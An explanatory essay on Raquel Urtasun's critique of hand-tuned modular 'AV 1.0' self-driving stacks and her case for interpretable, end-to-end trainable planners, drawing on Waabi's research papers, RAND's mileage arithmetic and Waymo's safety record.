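# Raquel Urtasun's critique of "AV 1.0" and her case for AI-first autonomous driving

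## Who Raquel Urtasun is and what she means by "AV 1.0"

Raquel Urtasun is a computer scientist and the founder and chief executive of Waabi, a Toronto company that makes software for driverless trucks. Since 2021 she has argued that most developers of autonomous vehicles (AVs) use an approach that cannot be deployed widely. In *GenAI advances can bring AVs to scale, says Waabi*, a 2024 article in the trade magazine Automotive World, she said the industry "has consolidated around a familiar approach". She calls that approach "AV 1.0" and added, "I don't believe it will allow deployment at scale."

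AV 1.0 is a driving system that engineers assemble from many separate pieces of software, tune by hand, and correct when something goes wrong on public roads. Urtasun grants that this approach has made progress. But she argues that its growth stalls short of deployment at scale, meaning large numbers of vehicles working on many kinds of road, in many places, at a cost a business can bear, because every new place and rare event requires so much engineering. She proposes replacing it with a single AI system that developers would train as a whole. Engineers could still inspect its workings, and it would handle situations that were absent from its training.

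### How a conventional stack handles one pedestrian

A self-driving vehicle's "stack" is all the software that turns sensor readings into steering, braking and acceleration. In the conference talk *An AI-First Approach to Enable Self-Driving at Scale*, Urtasun (2021) described a sequence of steps that she said almost every stack in the industry follows. Two papers from other developers described much the same sequence that year: *Autonomy 2.0* (Jain, Del Pero and colleagues, 2021), from the self-driving unit of the ride-hailing company Lyft, and *Reimagining an autonomous vehicle* (Hawke, E and colleagues, 2021), from the London company Wayve. Suppose a truck is nearing a junction where a man is about to step off the kerb.

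In the first step, sensing, lidar measures distance with laser pulses and returns a cloud of points, while cameras and radar add their own readings. At this stage, the man appears in the data only as a cluster of points and a patch of pixels. Next, in a step called localization, the software matches the readings to a detailed map that the company prepared beforehand and works out the truck's position to within a few centimetres. The map also supplies the fixed surroundings and the traffic rules, so the data now include a crossing beside the cluster of points.

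Detection, which engineers usually call perception, turns the points and pixels into a list of objects. Neural networks trained on hand-labelled sensor recordings give each object a category (such as "pedestrian"), a 3D position, a size and a direction. Later modules work mostly from this list and never receive whatever it leaves out. Hawke and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian walking a bicycle, who may fit badly into the categories engineers chose in advance.

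Prediction takes the last few seconds of the man's movement and produces a likely path for the next few. The software uses that path to estimate which part of the road he will occupy and how likely a collision is.

Planning then has to settle whether the truck gives way, and exactly what path and speed it follows. In the stacks that Jain and colleagues describe, the motion planner searches through possible trajectories for the one with the lowest cost. In simplified form:

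$$\tau^{*} = \arg\min_{\tau} \sum_i w_i\, c_i(\tau)$$

Here $\tau$ is a candidate trajectory. Each $c_i$ is a penalty that an engineer has written, such as one for harsh acceleration, passing too close to someone or breaking a traffic rule, and $w_i$ is the weight the engineer gives it. If the weight on closeness is too small, the truck brushes past the man, and if it is too large, the truck stops for everybody who stands near a kerb. When testing reveals a situation the existing terms handle badly, somebody has to write a new term or rebalance the weights.

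The last step, control, converts the chosen trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands. The sequence repeats a fraction of a second later.

AV 1.0 contains AI, often a good deal of it. Jain and colleagues reported in 2021 that learned networks already handled most of perception and prediction, while people still wrote the rules for planning and simulation. Urtasun gives her fullest definition in FreightWaves' *Waabi and Volvo Autonomous Solutions announce partnership* (February 2025), where she describes engineered systems in which AI "plays a very secondary role," with small models used throughout a structure that people manage. She also counts the development process as part of AV 1.0, in which large teams drive many miles to find the next case the system can't handle, build a bigger dataset, and repeat.

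The label "AV 1.0" covers both a modular design and a reliance on road mileage, but a company could have one without the other. It could keep its separate modules and test them mostly in simulation, or it could train one network end to end on data from an enormous fleet. An argument against relying on road mileage is therefore not an argument against modules, and each argument needs its own evidence.

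### From Uber to Waabi

Urtasun formed her view of the conventional approach while working in the industry. She was an AI researcher and professor of computer science at the University of Toronto when Uber recruited her in 2017 to run the Toronto office of its self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group. Uber made her the unit's chief scientist a year later, according to Global News' *Raquel Urtasun starts Toronto self-driving company Waabi, after leaving Uber* (2021). After the pandemic disrupted demand for travel, Uber sold the unit to Aurora, a self-driving developer. Urtasun founded Waabi in January 2021. She told Global News that the longer she had worked in the industry, the clearer it became that "the traditional way of doing things" was not the right approach.

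Waabi launched publicly on 8 June 2021 with $83.5 million in funding, one of the largest first major investment rounds a Canadian company had raised (Private Capital Journal, 2021). The venture firm Khosla Ventures led the round. Uber, which had sold Urtasun's old unit, and Aurora, which had bought it, both invested, as did the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Fei-Fei Li. Waabi's founding claim was that the usual method of developing self-driving vehicles was inadequate. Later that year, Urtasun told James (2021), in *Raquel Urtasun explains Waabi's 'AI-first' approach to autonomy*, that Aurora's share was minor and gave it no special rights. Waabi had 40 people by then, whereas a typical developer had thousands of engineers, according to her conference talk.

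The announcement said that seventeen years after the first DARPA Grand Challenge, the US military's 2004 race for driverless vehicles, commercial deployment was still "limited to very simple and small operational domains". An operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a driving system is meant to work. Waabi blamed what it called the "traditional approach" to engineering, which it said produced software that made too little use of AI and needed complex, slow tuning by hand. It said this made expansion costly, especially where the software had to handle rare and unpredictable events.

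Waabi chose long-haul trucking as its first market. The announcement cited a chronic shortage of drivers and a poor safety record. Urtasun also gave James a technical reason, which was that motorway driving is hard but easier than city driving. That makes trucking a sensible place for a small company to start, but success on motorways would be only partial evidence for a method whose selling point is wide deployment.

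### The two approaches she rejects

Waabi's launch announcement argued against only one approach to self-driving. By the autumn of 2021, Urtasun was also arguing against a second, which hands the whole job to one large neural network. Readers who miss this second argument tend to think she advocates that approach.

In the interview with James, Urtasun divided the existing field into two approaches. The traditional approach uses AI only "to solve small subproblems within an overly complicated system". The other is black-box AI, a learned system that maps sensor data to driving actions with no intermediate results a person can read. "Neither is suitable for commercial deployment of self-driving technology," she said.

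She gave two arguments against the black box, both of which she had made in the conference talk a month earlier. First, such a system learns from examples, so it needs examples of rare and dangerous situations, including some that end in a collision. A developer may be unable to gather those, or may have no ethical way to. Second, if nobody can trace why the system made a decision, it is very hard to verify that it will behave safely, and she expected regulators to be reluctant to approve it.

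Waabi planned a third approach. Urtasun calls it "AI-first", meaning that a single AI system takes in the sensor data and produces the driving decision. Developers train the whole system together from data, as they would a black box, but engineers can read its intermediate results, as they can with a conventional stack. Much of the training and testing would take place in a simulator that reacts to the driving system's actions.

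Urtasun's division is useful, but her competitors do not fit neatly into it. She did not name any company as a maker of black boxes. Wayve looks like the obvious candidate but fits only partly. Hawke and colleagues wanted to combine most of the conventional stack into one neural network, but they also listed the ability to explain failures among the field's main research challenges, kept conventional control methods for following a trajectory, and expected separate, readable safety mechanisms around the network.

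The stack that Jain and colleagues at Lyft proposed fits her third category almost exactly. All its parts would learn together, using a reactive simulator built from recorded driving and a learned picture of the scene that engineers could convert into readable form. They published the proposal in July 2021, a month after Waabi's launch and four months before Urtasun described her approach to James as "unique in the industry", so her general design was not unique. The two plans did differ on data. Jain and colleagues thought that capturing enough rare events would probably take hundreds of millions of miles of human driving, which ordinary cars with cheap sensors would have to record. Urtasun said her system would learn from far less, and that simulation would replace most of the driving. If anything about Waabi's approach was unique in 2021, it was these two claims, which only results could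 confirm.

### Where "AV 1.0" and "AV 2.0" come from

Urtasun was criticizing this approach before she called it "AV 1.0". In 2021 she usually called it "traditional", both in Waabi's launch announcement and in the abstract for an October lecture at the University of Waterloo (Urtasun, *An AI-first Approach to Self-driving*, 2021). In the 2024 interview she said "what I call 'AV 1.0'", but others had used the term years before. Hawke and colleagues contrasted "AV1.0" with "AV2.0" in August 2021, and one of them, Wayve's chief executive Alex Kendall, used "AV2.0" in the title of a workshop keynote that year (Kendall, *AV2.0*, 2021). Jain and colleagues had written of "Autonomy 1.0" and "Autonomy 2.0" in July 2021. They blamed slow progress on hand-engineering, over-reliance on road testing and the cost of fleets, each of which is close to a criticism Waabi made at its launch.

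People define "AV 1.0" and "AV 2.0" differently. Lyft's engineers saw planning by hand-written rules as the defining fault of the first generation. Hawke and colleagues emphasized its use of narrow components joined by hand-designed interfaces. Yee's blog post for the chipmaker Nvidia, *AV 2.0, the Next Big Wayve in Self-Driving Cars*, described AV 1.0 as an effort to perfect perception with several neural networks, and AV 2.0 as the move to large, unified models that can run several parts of the stack.

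"AV 2.0" has a less settled meaning than "AV 1.0", and Urtasun's own use of it has changed. In a February 2025 interview with FreightWaves, she described AV 2.0 as a single AI system that does everything driving requires. She said such systems are hard to verify and replace brute force by people with brute force by chips and data centres. She had already made this objection to black-box systems, but the reporter still classed Waabi's product as AV 2.0. A year later, she used the term approvingly in an interview with the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, which Waabi's press page dates to 12 March 2026. She spoke of "AV 2.0 and systems that can reason" as a solution that finally scales. That wording comes from a second-hand summary, AgentLab's *Level 4 Autonomous Trucks* (2026), and it is unclear whether the reasoning is part of AV 2.0 or an addition to it. Her position has changed less than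 her vocabulary. She still wants one learned system and thinks that more data and computing power will not be enough.

According to the same summary, she recalled that when Waabi started this was "a very contrarian view". That is fair relative to what most of the industry was building. Jain and colleagues also described a field that had split the driving task into modules and left planning to rules. But two other developers published the same diagnosis within about two months of her launch, and the investment firm Sequoia Capital's introduction to a podcast with Kendall, *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, calls Wayve's founding idea of 2017 "contrarian".

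Urtasun's company, Waabi, also sells the alternative she recommends. It raised $750 million in January 2026, and in September its chief operating officer, Lior Ron, expected deployment across the southern United States by 2027, once the truck maker Volvo finished its technical validation (Nichols, 2026, *Waabi COO says company's autonomous trucks are ready for deployment*). By December, Waabi's trucks were carrying cement for data centres in Texas under a partnership with the AI infrastructure company Crusoe (Nichols, 2026, *Waabi's autonomous trucks are now delivering cement for data centres in Texas*).

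Her rivals also have a commercial interest in the debate. Aurora sells a hybrid of learned and engineered parts as "verifiable AI". When its chief executive, Chris Urmson, and Urtasun each published an account of their methods in 2024, FreightWaves called the two accounts "dueling blog posts". Torc, another developer of driverless trucks, markets its own system as "AV 3.0". Nvidia, whose blog helped to spread the term "AV 2.0", also has an interest in the outcome because it invested in Waabi and its computers run Waabi's driving software.

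## Why she says hand-tuned modules and road mileage cannot scale

Urtasun made two criticisms of AV 1.0 in her October 2021 talk at TransformX, an AI conference. The first was that modules people design and tune separately lose information and become harder to improve as their number grows. The second was that no fleet can drive enough miles to encounter every rare event or to demonstrate its safety.

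### What gets lost between modules

Urtasun argued in the talk that people cannot handle much data by hand, so engineers design very small interfaces that pass little information from one module to the next. The vehicle becomes "more and more blind" as its processing gets more sophisticated. She said later modules have no way to correct an earlier module's mistake.

Information theory supports part of this. Under the data-processing inequality, no amount of processing can recover information that a message left out, so if the detector's list omits a pedestrian, no planner can find him in it. But the stack runs again a fraction of a second later, and the detector or the radar may detect him then, so "impossible" is too strong. The danger comes when the detector repeats its mistake from one cycle to the next, or when the truck has no time for another cycle.

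In the interview with James a month later, she added that motion planners with handcrafted cost functions cannot "properly leverage uncertainty". An invented example shows how this fault combines with the narrow interface.

Suppose a truck approaches a crossing at dusk, and its detector gives a shape beside the kerb a score of 0.4 for "pedestrian". If the score is accurate, 40 of every 100 such shapes are people. The engineers have set the detector's threshold at 0.5 so that the truck won't brake for shadows and postboxes. The detector therefore drops the shape, the planner receives no record of it, and the truck keeps its speed.

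Now suppose the planner had received the 0.4. Say that slowing gently costs 1 unit, that hitting someone costs 10,000, and that a person standing there steps out in front of the truck one time in 20. The expected cost of keeping speed is

$$0.4 \times 0.05 \times 10{,}000 = 200$$

which is far more than 1, so the truck should slow. With these numbers it should slow whenever the chance of a person exceeds 0.002, and the detector's threshold was 250 times too high. On a faster road with a lorry close behind, though, the only way to slow in time might be emergency braking, at a cost of 300. Then the break-even probability is 0.6, and a score of 0.4 is not enough. No single threshold suits both cases, because the right one depends on what the truck can do about the shape, and the detector has no information about that.

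Engineers could fix much of this without giving up modules. The detector could pass on every candidate above 0.01, say, together with its probability. The planner could then minimise expected cost instead of the cost for a fixed list of objects:

$$\tau^{*} = \arg\min_{\tau} \sum_i w_i\, \mathbb{E}\left[c_i(\tau)\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the possible states of the scene, weighted by their probabilities. A tracker could also add up weak evidence from several frames, so that a shape scoring 0.4 again and again would eventually count as a person.

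This works only if the scores are true probabilities, which the raw outputs of neural networks often are not. The number of possible scenes also grows quickly. If each of ten doubtful objects may be absent or may follow any of three paths, the scene has $4^{10}$ possible states, just over a million, so the planner needs shortcuts. And a hand-written interface still omits whatever nobody thought to include, such as which way the man is looking. The example is therefore strong evidence against hard cut-offs and thin interfaces, but much weaker evidence against dividing the work into modules.

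### Why each fix takes longer

In the TransformX talk, Urtasun also said that when a vehicle makes an error on the road, staff classify the error and hand it to a team, which typically builds another small model to handle it. The stack ends up with "hundreds and hundreds" of interdependent models, and each new one needs maintenance and more people.

In the same invented truck, a small change to one module affects the others. If engineers lower the detector's threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 to catch the pedestrian, the prediction module receives more phantom objects and produces paths for them. The planner, whose weights engineers tuned on a cleaner list, then brakes too often. The planning team changes the weights and has to check every other situation they affect. Urtasun said that even a very small change takes "almost a quarter or more" to reach production, because engineers work through the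 modules one at a time. In her own design, she said, it could take as little as a day.

Sven Strohband, an investor at Khosla Ventures, gave a similar account on the firm's podcast. He was lead engineer of Stanley, the Stanford car that won the second DARPA Grand Challenge in 2005, but his firm also led Waabi's first funding round. He said each new corner case affects more code as a team progresses, so the team slows down just when it needs to go faster. On the same podcast, Urtasun said the piece-by-piece method makes incremental progress but is "never going to get there".

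Urtasun's "quarter" is weaker evidence than it sounds. She had spent four years at Uber when she said it, but she named no company and gave no measurements. Some of those three months presumably go on safety testing. A system trained as a whole needs that testing too, since retraining can change any part of its behaviour, so comparing the quarter with a day is fair only if both periods include the same checks.

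Better support for the claim that hand-tuned modules cannot scale comes from Waymo, a rival with nothing to gain from agreeing with Waabi. The robotaxi company began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and is the largest operator of driverless cars in the United States. In Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, recalls that the industry first built separate modules to detect pedestrians, track cars and read traffic lights. He writes that this "modular spaghetti becomes unmaintainable at scale".

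### Miles for finding faults and for training

Developers drive on public roads to find rare events, collect training data and show that a system is safe. Urtasun objects to all three uses, but her objection is much stronger against some than others.

Urtasun said on the Khosla Ventures podcast that a developer might need to drive millions or billions of miles to see some rare events even once. If an event happens on average once in $N$ miles, a fleet has to drive about $3N$ miles for a 95% chance of encountering it. For an event that happens once in 10 million miles, that means about 30 million miles, and the developer would learn little from one encounter about how the event might vary.

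This problem is smaller for fleets that drive more. In 2021, Waymo was driving a little over 100,000 miles a week, according to a summary of another TransformX talk published by Scale, the data company behind the conference. At that rate, a fleet would encounter a one-in-10-million-mile event about every two years. Waymo now drives millions of miles a week, and a fleet driving two million would encounter the same event about every five weeks. Urtasun's argument is therefore weaker now than when she first made it, at least against the biggest fleet.

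Even so, Thirumalai accepts that nobody can find every edge case on the road, and says Waymo looks for some of them in closed-loop simulation, where virtual traffic reacts to the car. But he disagrees with Urtasun, who wants to use road driving only for validation. He insists there is "no substitute" for miles with nobody at the wheel, since these expose situations that human supervisors and simulators hide. This is plausible, because a safety driver who takes over early prevents the difficult part from happening, and a simulator can only produce behaviour that its builders or their data put into it.

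In her 2024 essay *The next frontier*, published on Waabi's website, Urtasun extended her objection to black boxes to include their training data, the recordings of human driving that large fleets collect. Even extraordinary amounts of these recordings, she wrote, contain too few dangerous situations. If one mile in a million contains a near-collision, 100 million miles of recordings yield 100 examples.

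Waymo's answer is that its driverless miles show how people respond to a driverless car's particular habits, which recordings of human drivers cannot. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company once relied heavily on recordings of manual driving, but its driverless miles now far exceed them. The driverless logs contain difficult cases but not the right responses to them. An evaluation model called the Critic therefore flags poor driving in the logs, and Waymo generates better alternatives to train on, then tests the retrained system in simulation.

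Both sides argue for standards that suit them. Axios pointed out in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that the safety standards Waymo promotes also favour the company with the longest record of real-world driving. A start-up with few trucks would prefer a standard that requires less road driving.

### How many miles would prove safety

Urtasun's strongest argument is that mileage does not prove a system is safe. In her 2024 essay, she wrote that the industry treats accumulated miles as a measure of readiness, and that its millions of miles were "nowhere near" enough for a comprehensive safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe to deploy. She gave no calculation, but Kalra and Paddock had already published one in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND.

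They started from the US death rate in 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Call the chance of a death in any one mile $F$, so that $F = 1.09 \times 10^{-8}$. If a vehicle is exactly as dangerous as the average human driver, the chance that it drives $n$ miles without a death is $(1-F)^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that the vehicle is no worse than that, a developer needs a run so long that a vehicle at the human rate would manage it only 5% of the time:

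$$(1-F)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-F)} \approx \frac{\ln 20}{F} = \frac{3.00}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

The approximation works because $\ln(1-F)$ is almost exactly $-F$ when $F$ is tiny. American driving averages three deaths every 275 million miles, and when three deaths are expected, there is about a 1 in 20 chance of none. A hundred vehicles driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

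That is the best case, because it assumes no deaths. With one death, the same method requires about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock estimate that measuring the vehicle's own death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles if that rate is close to the human one, or about 400 years for the same hundred vehicles.

The calculation also assumes that every mile carries the same risk, which in practice requires unchanged software and an unchanged mix of roads. A developer who corrects a fault after 100 million miles has, strictly speaking, a new system with no miles behind it, and the formula doesn't specify how much of the old record still counts. A company that uses the same fleet both to find faults and to prove safety therefore weakens its proof with each fault it fixes. The benchmark is also crude because it covers all American traffic, including motorcycles and heavy trucks, on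 every kind of road. Strohband made a related point on the podcast when he said that motorway miles may be trivial compared with miles in Manhattan.

The distances are manageable for more common harms. Americans reported 77 injuries per 100 million miles in 2013, for which the same formula gives just under 4 million injury-free miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot demonstrate safety, but they also called extensive testing on public roads essential and warned that some uncertainty would remain whatever other methods developers invented. Their report supports Urtasun's objection to treating miles as proof but does not endorse a replacement.

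### Waymo's record

Waymo had test-driven about 1.3 million miles when Kalra and Paddock wrote. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, according to Waymo's published safety data. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. They had 95% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, about three where human drivers would have had 58. As the RAND arithmetic predicts, the result is clear for injuries but not yet for deaths alone, where Waymo says it still has too few miles for statistical significance.

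These comparisons are Waymo's own, but the company publishes the underlying crash lists and has put its methods through peer review. The comparisons pool many software versions and cover only surface streets, in cities with almost no snow. An independent check by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) also found fewer crashes. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reported 68% fewer crashes of the sort people normally report to the police, though the institute's president added that this was "on a limited scale". The sample was roughly 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. Two journalists reached a compatible conclusion in Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, for which one of them read reports of 78 crashes serious enough to injure someone or set off an airbag.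 Many involved serious mistakes by other drivers, and when a Waymo car was at fault, it had almost always been too cautious.

Waymo judges each new release by a separate safety case. It calls these mileage figures a retrospective check, and none of the mileage served as proof before deployment. Urtasun's account of an industry that counts miles to decide when it is ready therefore poorly describes its largest operator. Waymo's service is also no longer small, with roughly half a million rides a week by November 2026.

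Waymo's trouble on freeways is more awkward for its own case. In May 2026 it recalled thousands of cars because they might drive onto flooded roads. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) reports that in June it recalled nearly 3,900 because they might enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and keep going. Cars kept driving into work zones, and one tried to pass police who were holding back traffic. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that on 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway driving across the country, which it had offered in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving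 cars*, 2026).

Freeway roadworks are common, yet Waymo's problem with them continued after hundreds of millions of miles of driving and a recall. That fits Urtasun's view that more mileage does not ensure coverage. But Waymo also runs tens of billions of miles in closed-loop simulation, and those didn't prevent the problem either, so the episode is poor evidence for simulation, the remedy she prefers. A simpler explanation is that Waymo has driven too little on freeways. It has so few freeway miles that it leaves them out of its safety comparison.

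### How much of Waymo's system is learned

Waymo no longer runs a hand-tuned stack, so its half a million weekly rides are not a serious problem for Urtasun's argument about modules. In its 2025 description, learned embeddings connect the parts of the system. These are lists of numbers whose meaning is set during training, and they replace the thin, hand-designed interfaces she criticized. Error signals from the final output can pass back through the whole model during training, so the early parts learn from driving mistakes that appear only at the end.

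One part of Waymo's model combines camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions. Another, trained with Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle ahead. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and proposes a path. Waymo compresses this large model into a smaller one with the same structure, and the smaller one drives the car.

Waymo's system keeps some older elements. The model also produces lists of objects and road features that engineers and other software can read, and Waymo still supplies it with detailed maps. A separate layer, which Waymo also describes as AI-based, checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law and can block it. Neither of Waymo's posts specifies how much hand-written code remains or how often the checking layer blocks a path.

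Thirumalai told Axios that "pure end-to-end systems" had not met Waymo's safety bar at the scale it operates. Axios listed Waabi among the companies building such systems, but Urtasun also rejects black boxes, and a learned system with readable intermediate results is close to what she asked for in 2021. Waymo, the leading operator, has therefore moved towards her position on modules but not on road miles. Nothing suggests that she prompted the change, since engineers at Lyft and Wayve were publishing similar diagnoses in the summer of 2021.

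The timing of Waymo's growth hints that larger models helped it expand. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and covered about 74,000 driverless miles there that year, compared with 20.9 million in 2024. According to Training Data's *Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov* (2026), half of its first 20 million rides came in the seven months before May 2026. But the change to larger models was gradual, neither post gives a date for it, and growth also depends on money, permits and the supply of cars. If the 2020 service still ran mostly on specialised modules, AV 1.0 was good enough to carry passengers around one city without a driver. Nobody can tell whether AV 1.0 could have reached half a million rides a week, because Waymo replaced it as the service grew.

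## A system trained as a whole that engineers can still inspect

Urtasun's alternative to hand-tuned modules and black boxes is software with three properties, each of which addresses a different fault in those approaches. She described it to James in 2021 as "end-to-end trainable, interpretable and capable of very complex reasoning".

With an "end-to-end trainable" system, engineers don't have to retune one module after another. With an "interpretable" one, they can trace a decision back to its reasons, which they can't do with a black box. "Capable of complex reasoning" is the vaguest of the three terms. Urtasun contrasts such a system with feed-forward networks, which pass data through once and, in her view, can make only "instantaneous decisions". Her system would use probabilistic inference and optimization to weigh what might happen. In a launch interview with the University of Toronto,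 she gave the example of a driver at an intersection, who works out what everybody is doing and how it will affect them.

A system can have all three properties and still consist of parts. When Waabi unveiled the Waabi Driver in 2022, it called the software "modular" and said that intermediate results let engineers trace every decision. Urtasun's main objection to the conventional approach is therefore that engineers tune the parts separately and by hand. Aurora's chief scientist, Drew Bagnell, points out in *AI Transparency* (2024) that some authors use "end-to-end" loosely, for any system through which training signals could in principle pass, even if developers train its modules on distinct tasks.

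### How the Neural Motion Planner chose a path

Urtasun's academic papers show how such a system can work. *End-To-End Interpretable Neural Motion Planner* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2019) describes an early version that she helped design while at Uber.

The planner feeds lidar readings and a detailed map into a shared neural network with two branches. One branch produces 3D detections of other road users and forecasts of their paths, which engineers can read. The other produces a "cost volume", a stack of grids, one for each moment in the next few seconds. Each cell holds a number, learned by the network rather than written by engineers, for how bad it would be for the vehicle to be in that place at that moment.

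The planner then samples many paths that the vehicle could physically drive, adds up the costs of the cells along each one, and picks the cheapest:

$$\tau^{*} = \arg\min_{\tau} \sum_t c^{t}(x^t, y^t)$$

Here $(x^t, y^t)$ is the vehicle's position on path $\tau$ at time $t$, and $c^t$ is the learned cost of being there.

People can label the objects in a recording, but nobody knows the correct cost of a patch of road. The training therefore uses recordings of human drivers and requires only that the human's path be cheaper than the alternatives:

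$$L_{\text{plan}} = \max_i \sum_t \left[\hat{c}^{\,t} - c_i^{t} + d_i^{t} + \gamma_i^{t}\right]_+$$

The cost of the human's position at time $t$ is $\hat{c}^{\,t}$, and $c_i^t$ is the cost of the position on alternative path $i$. The distance between those positions is $d_i^t$, and $\gamma_i^t$ is an extra penalty if the alternative hits something or breaks a traffic rule at that moment. The brackets with a plus sign turn negative values into zero. To avoid adding to the loss, an alternative must cost more than the human's path by a margin that grows with its distance from that path and with any extra penalty. Training adds this loss to the loss for detections and forecasts, and adjusts the whole network to reduce both.

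Suppose that in a recording, a pedestrian steps into the road and the human driver slows down. The invented costs below are for one, two and three seconds ahead.

| Path | Costs before training | Total | Costs after training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down (the human's choice) | 2, 2, 1 | 5 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 |
| Keep speed | 1, 1, 2 | 4 | 2, 4, 17 | 23 |
| Change lane | 2, 4, 3 | 9 | 2, 3, 4 | 9 |

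Before training, the keep-speed path has the lowest cost, so the planner would choose it and hit the pedestrian. Suppose this path is 1, 3 and 6 metres from the human's at the three moments, and the collision at three seconds adds a penalty of 10. Its loss is $2 + 4 + 15 = 21$. If the lane change is 1, 2 and 3 metres from the human's path and hits nothing, its loss is only 2. Training uses the path with the largest loss, so it raises the costs along the keep-speed path and lowers them along the human's. With the costs on the right, every margin is satisfied and the loss is zero.

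Zeng and colleagues tested the Neural Motion Planner on recordings from several North American cities and found that its plans were safer than those of every method they compared it with. *Perceive, Predict, and Plan* (Sadat, Casas and colleagues, 2020) later compared it with a network trained simply to copy the human driver's path. Over five seconds, 5.2% of the planner's plans led to a collision, against 12.3% of the copying network's, although the copying network ended up closer to the human's position, 3.4 metres away on average against 5.6. Closeness to a good driver's path is a poor measure of safety because a plan that stays close to the path may still hit a parked car.

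### Making the forecast part of the decision

The Neural Motion Planner was less interpretable than its paper's title suggests. Separate branches produced its detections and its cost volume, and the planner used only the cost volume. An engineer could therefore see that the system had correctly detected a pedestrian even when the planner chose a path through that pedestrian.

Sadat, Urtasun and colleagues identified the problem, writing that the planner "might ignore detections or motion forecasts". Four years later, the Waabi paper *QuAD* (Biswas, Casas and colleagues, 2024) stated that the readable outputs of such planners cannot explain their decisions.

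Sadat and colleagues fixed this by making the planner use the readable result. Their network, P3, predicts "occupancy", the probability that a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian will be in each cell of a grid at each moment. The safety cost of a path comes directly from those probabilities:

$$C_{\text{safety}} = \sum_{t,\,k} \left( a_k\, p_k^{t} + b_k\, s^{t}\, q_k^{t} \right)$$

For each class of road user $k$, $p_k^t$ is the highest occupancy probability anywhere under the vehicle at time $t$. The second term multiplies the vehicle's speed $s^t$ by $q_k^t$, the highest probability anywhere under the vehicle or within a safety margin around it. Training sets the weights $a_k$ and $b_k$. A detector with a threshold of 0.5 would delete the doubtful shape beside the kerb, but here the shape reaches the planner with its probability of 0.4. Passing it at 20 metres a second instead of 10 doubles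 the second term.

P3's results also show how much it helps to train the parts together. When the planner used detected objects and their predicted paths, joint training reduced the collision rate over five seconds from 2.94% to 2.21%. When the planner used occupancy instead, joint training reduced the rate only from 1.96% to 1.78%. Switching from objects to occupancy without joint training reduced it from 2.94% to 1.96%. Most of the improvement therefore came from a better interface between the parts, which engineers could also build into a modular stack.

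The next planner in the series used less joint training. In *MP3*, Casas, Sadat and Urtasun (2021) removed the need for a detailed map by having the network predict lanes and drivable areas from lidar. They trained the predictions first, froze them, and then trained the planner's weights, because they found this more stable than training end to end. MP3 also relied on a separate camera system to read traffic lights. It completed 74% of 164 difficult simulated scenarios, compared with 23% for the Neural Motion Planner. The Neural Motion Planner was not told where to turn, but a version that was told did no better.

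QuAD, which went back to using a detailed map, reverses the usual order of work. It first generates the paths the truck could take, then computes occupancy only at points on and around them. Rounding nearby points to the same half-metre cell cuts the number of points from millions to tens of thousands, and the time per decision from about 700 milliseconds to 250. The price was a rise in collisions from about 1% of runs to 2%. Each path's total cost is

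$$J(\tau) = \sum_i w_i\, f_i(\tau, \psi)$$

where $\psi$ is the occupancy model and the $f_i$ are penalties for likely collisions, discomfort, speeding, leaving the lane and so on.

This formula is nearly the same as the conventional planner's. People still choose the penalties, but the weights come from training, and the collision penalties use probabilities instead of a fixed list of objects. Like MP3, QuAD trains in two stages, so a bad driving decision doesn't correct the occupancy model. Biswas and colleagues freeze the model because doing so "maintains the interpretability" of its output. If planning errors could alter the occupancy model, it might learn to predict a phantom car wherever human drivers happened to keep away. The plans might improve, but engineers could no longer trust the model's output. End-to-end training and interpretability, both goals of Urtasun's programme, can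 therefore conflict, and Biswas and colleagues prioritized interpretability in QuAD.

QuAD is also a modest example of reasoning. It compares many possible paths for the truck, but its forecast for a given place and time is the same for every path. It can predict how other drivers will affect the truck, as in Urtasun's intersection example, but not whether a driver would make room if the truck began to merge.

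### What Waabi has not published

Nobody outside Waabi can tell how much of QuAD remains in its trucks. Later titles on Waabi's research list concern occupancy forecasting without human labels, joint detection and forecasting, and learning to drive through self-play. In *Meet us at CVPR 2026* (2026), Waabi announced a paper on DriveGATr, a network that models the behaviour of other road users and is not a complete driving system. Other researchers are still working with QuAD's approach. *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026), for example, cites QuAD and presents a method that also learns costs by querying the places a vehicle could reach.

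Waabi's claims for its product are much broader than those in its papers. Its *Redefining safety* page describes the Waabi Driver as "fully interpretable" and able to show exactly why it made a decision. The page doesn't specify which intermediate results engineers can read, whether the planner depends on them, or which parts Waabi trains together. QuAD and the Neural Motion Planner differ on these points, although both papers have "interpretable" in their titles.

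### The case against black-box imitation

In her 2024 essay, Urtasun linked black-box systems' need for large amounts of fleet data to their lack of human-readable abstractions and their inability to reason with such abstractions.

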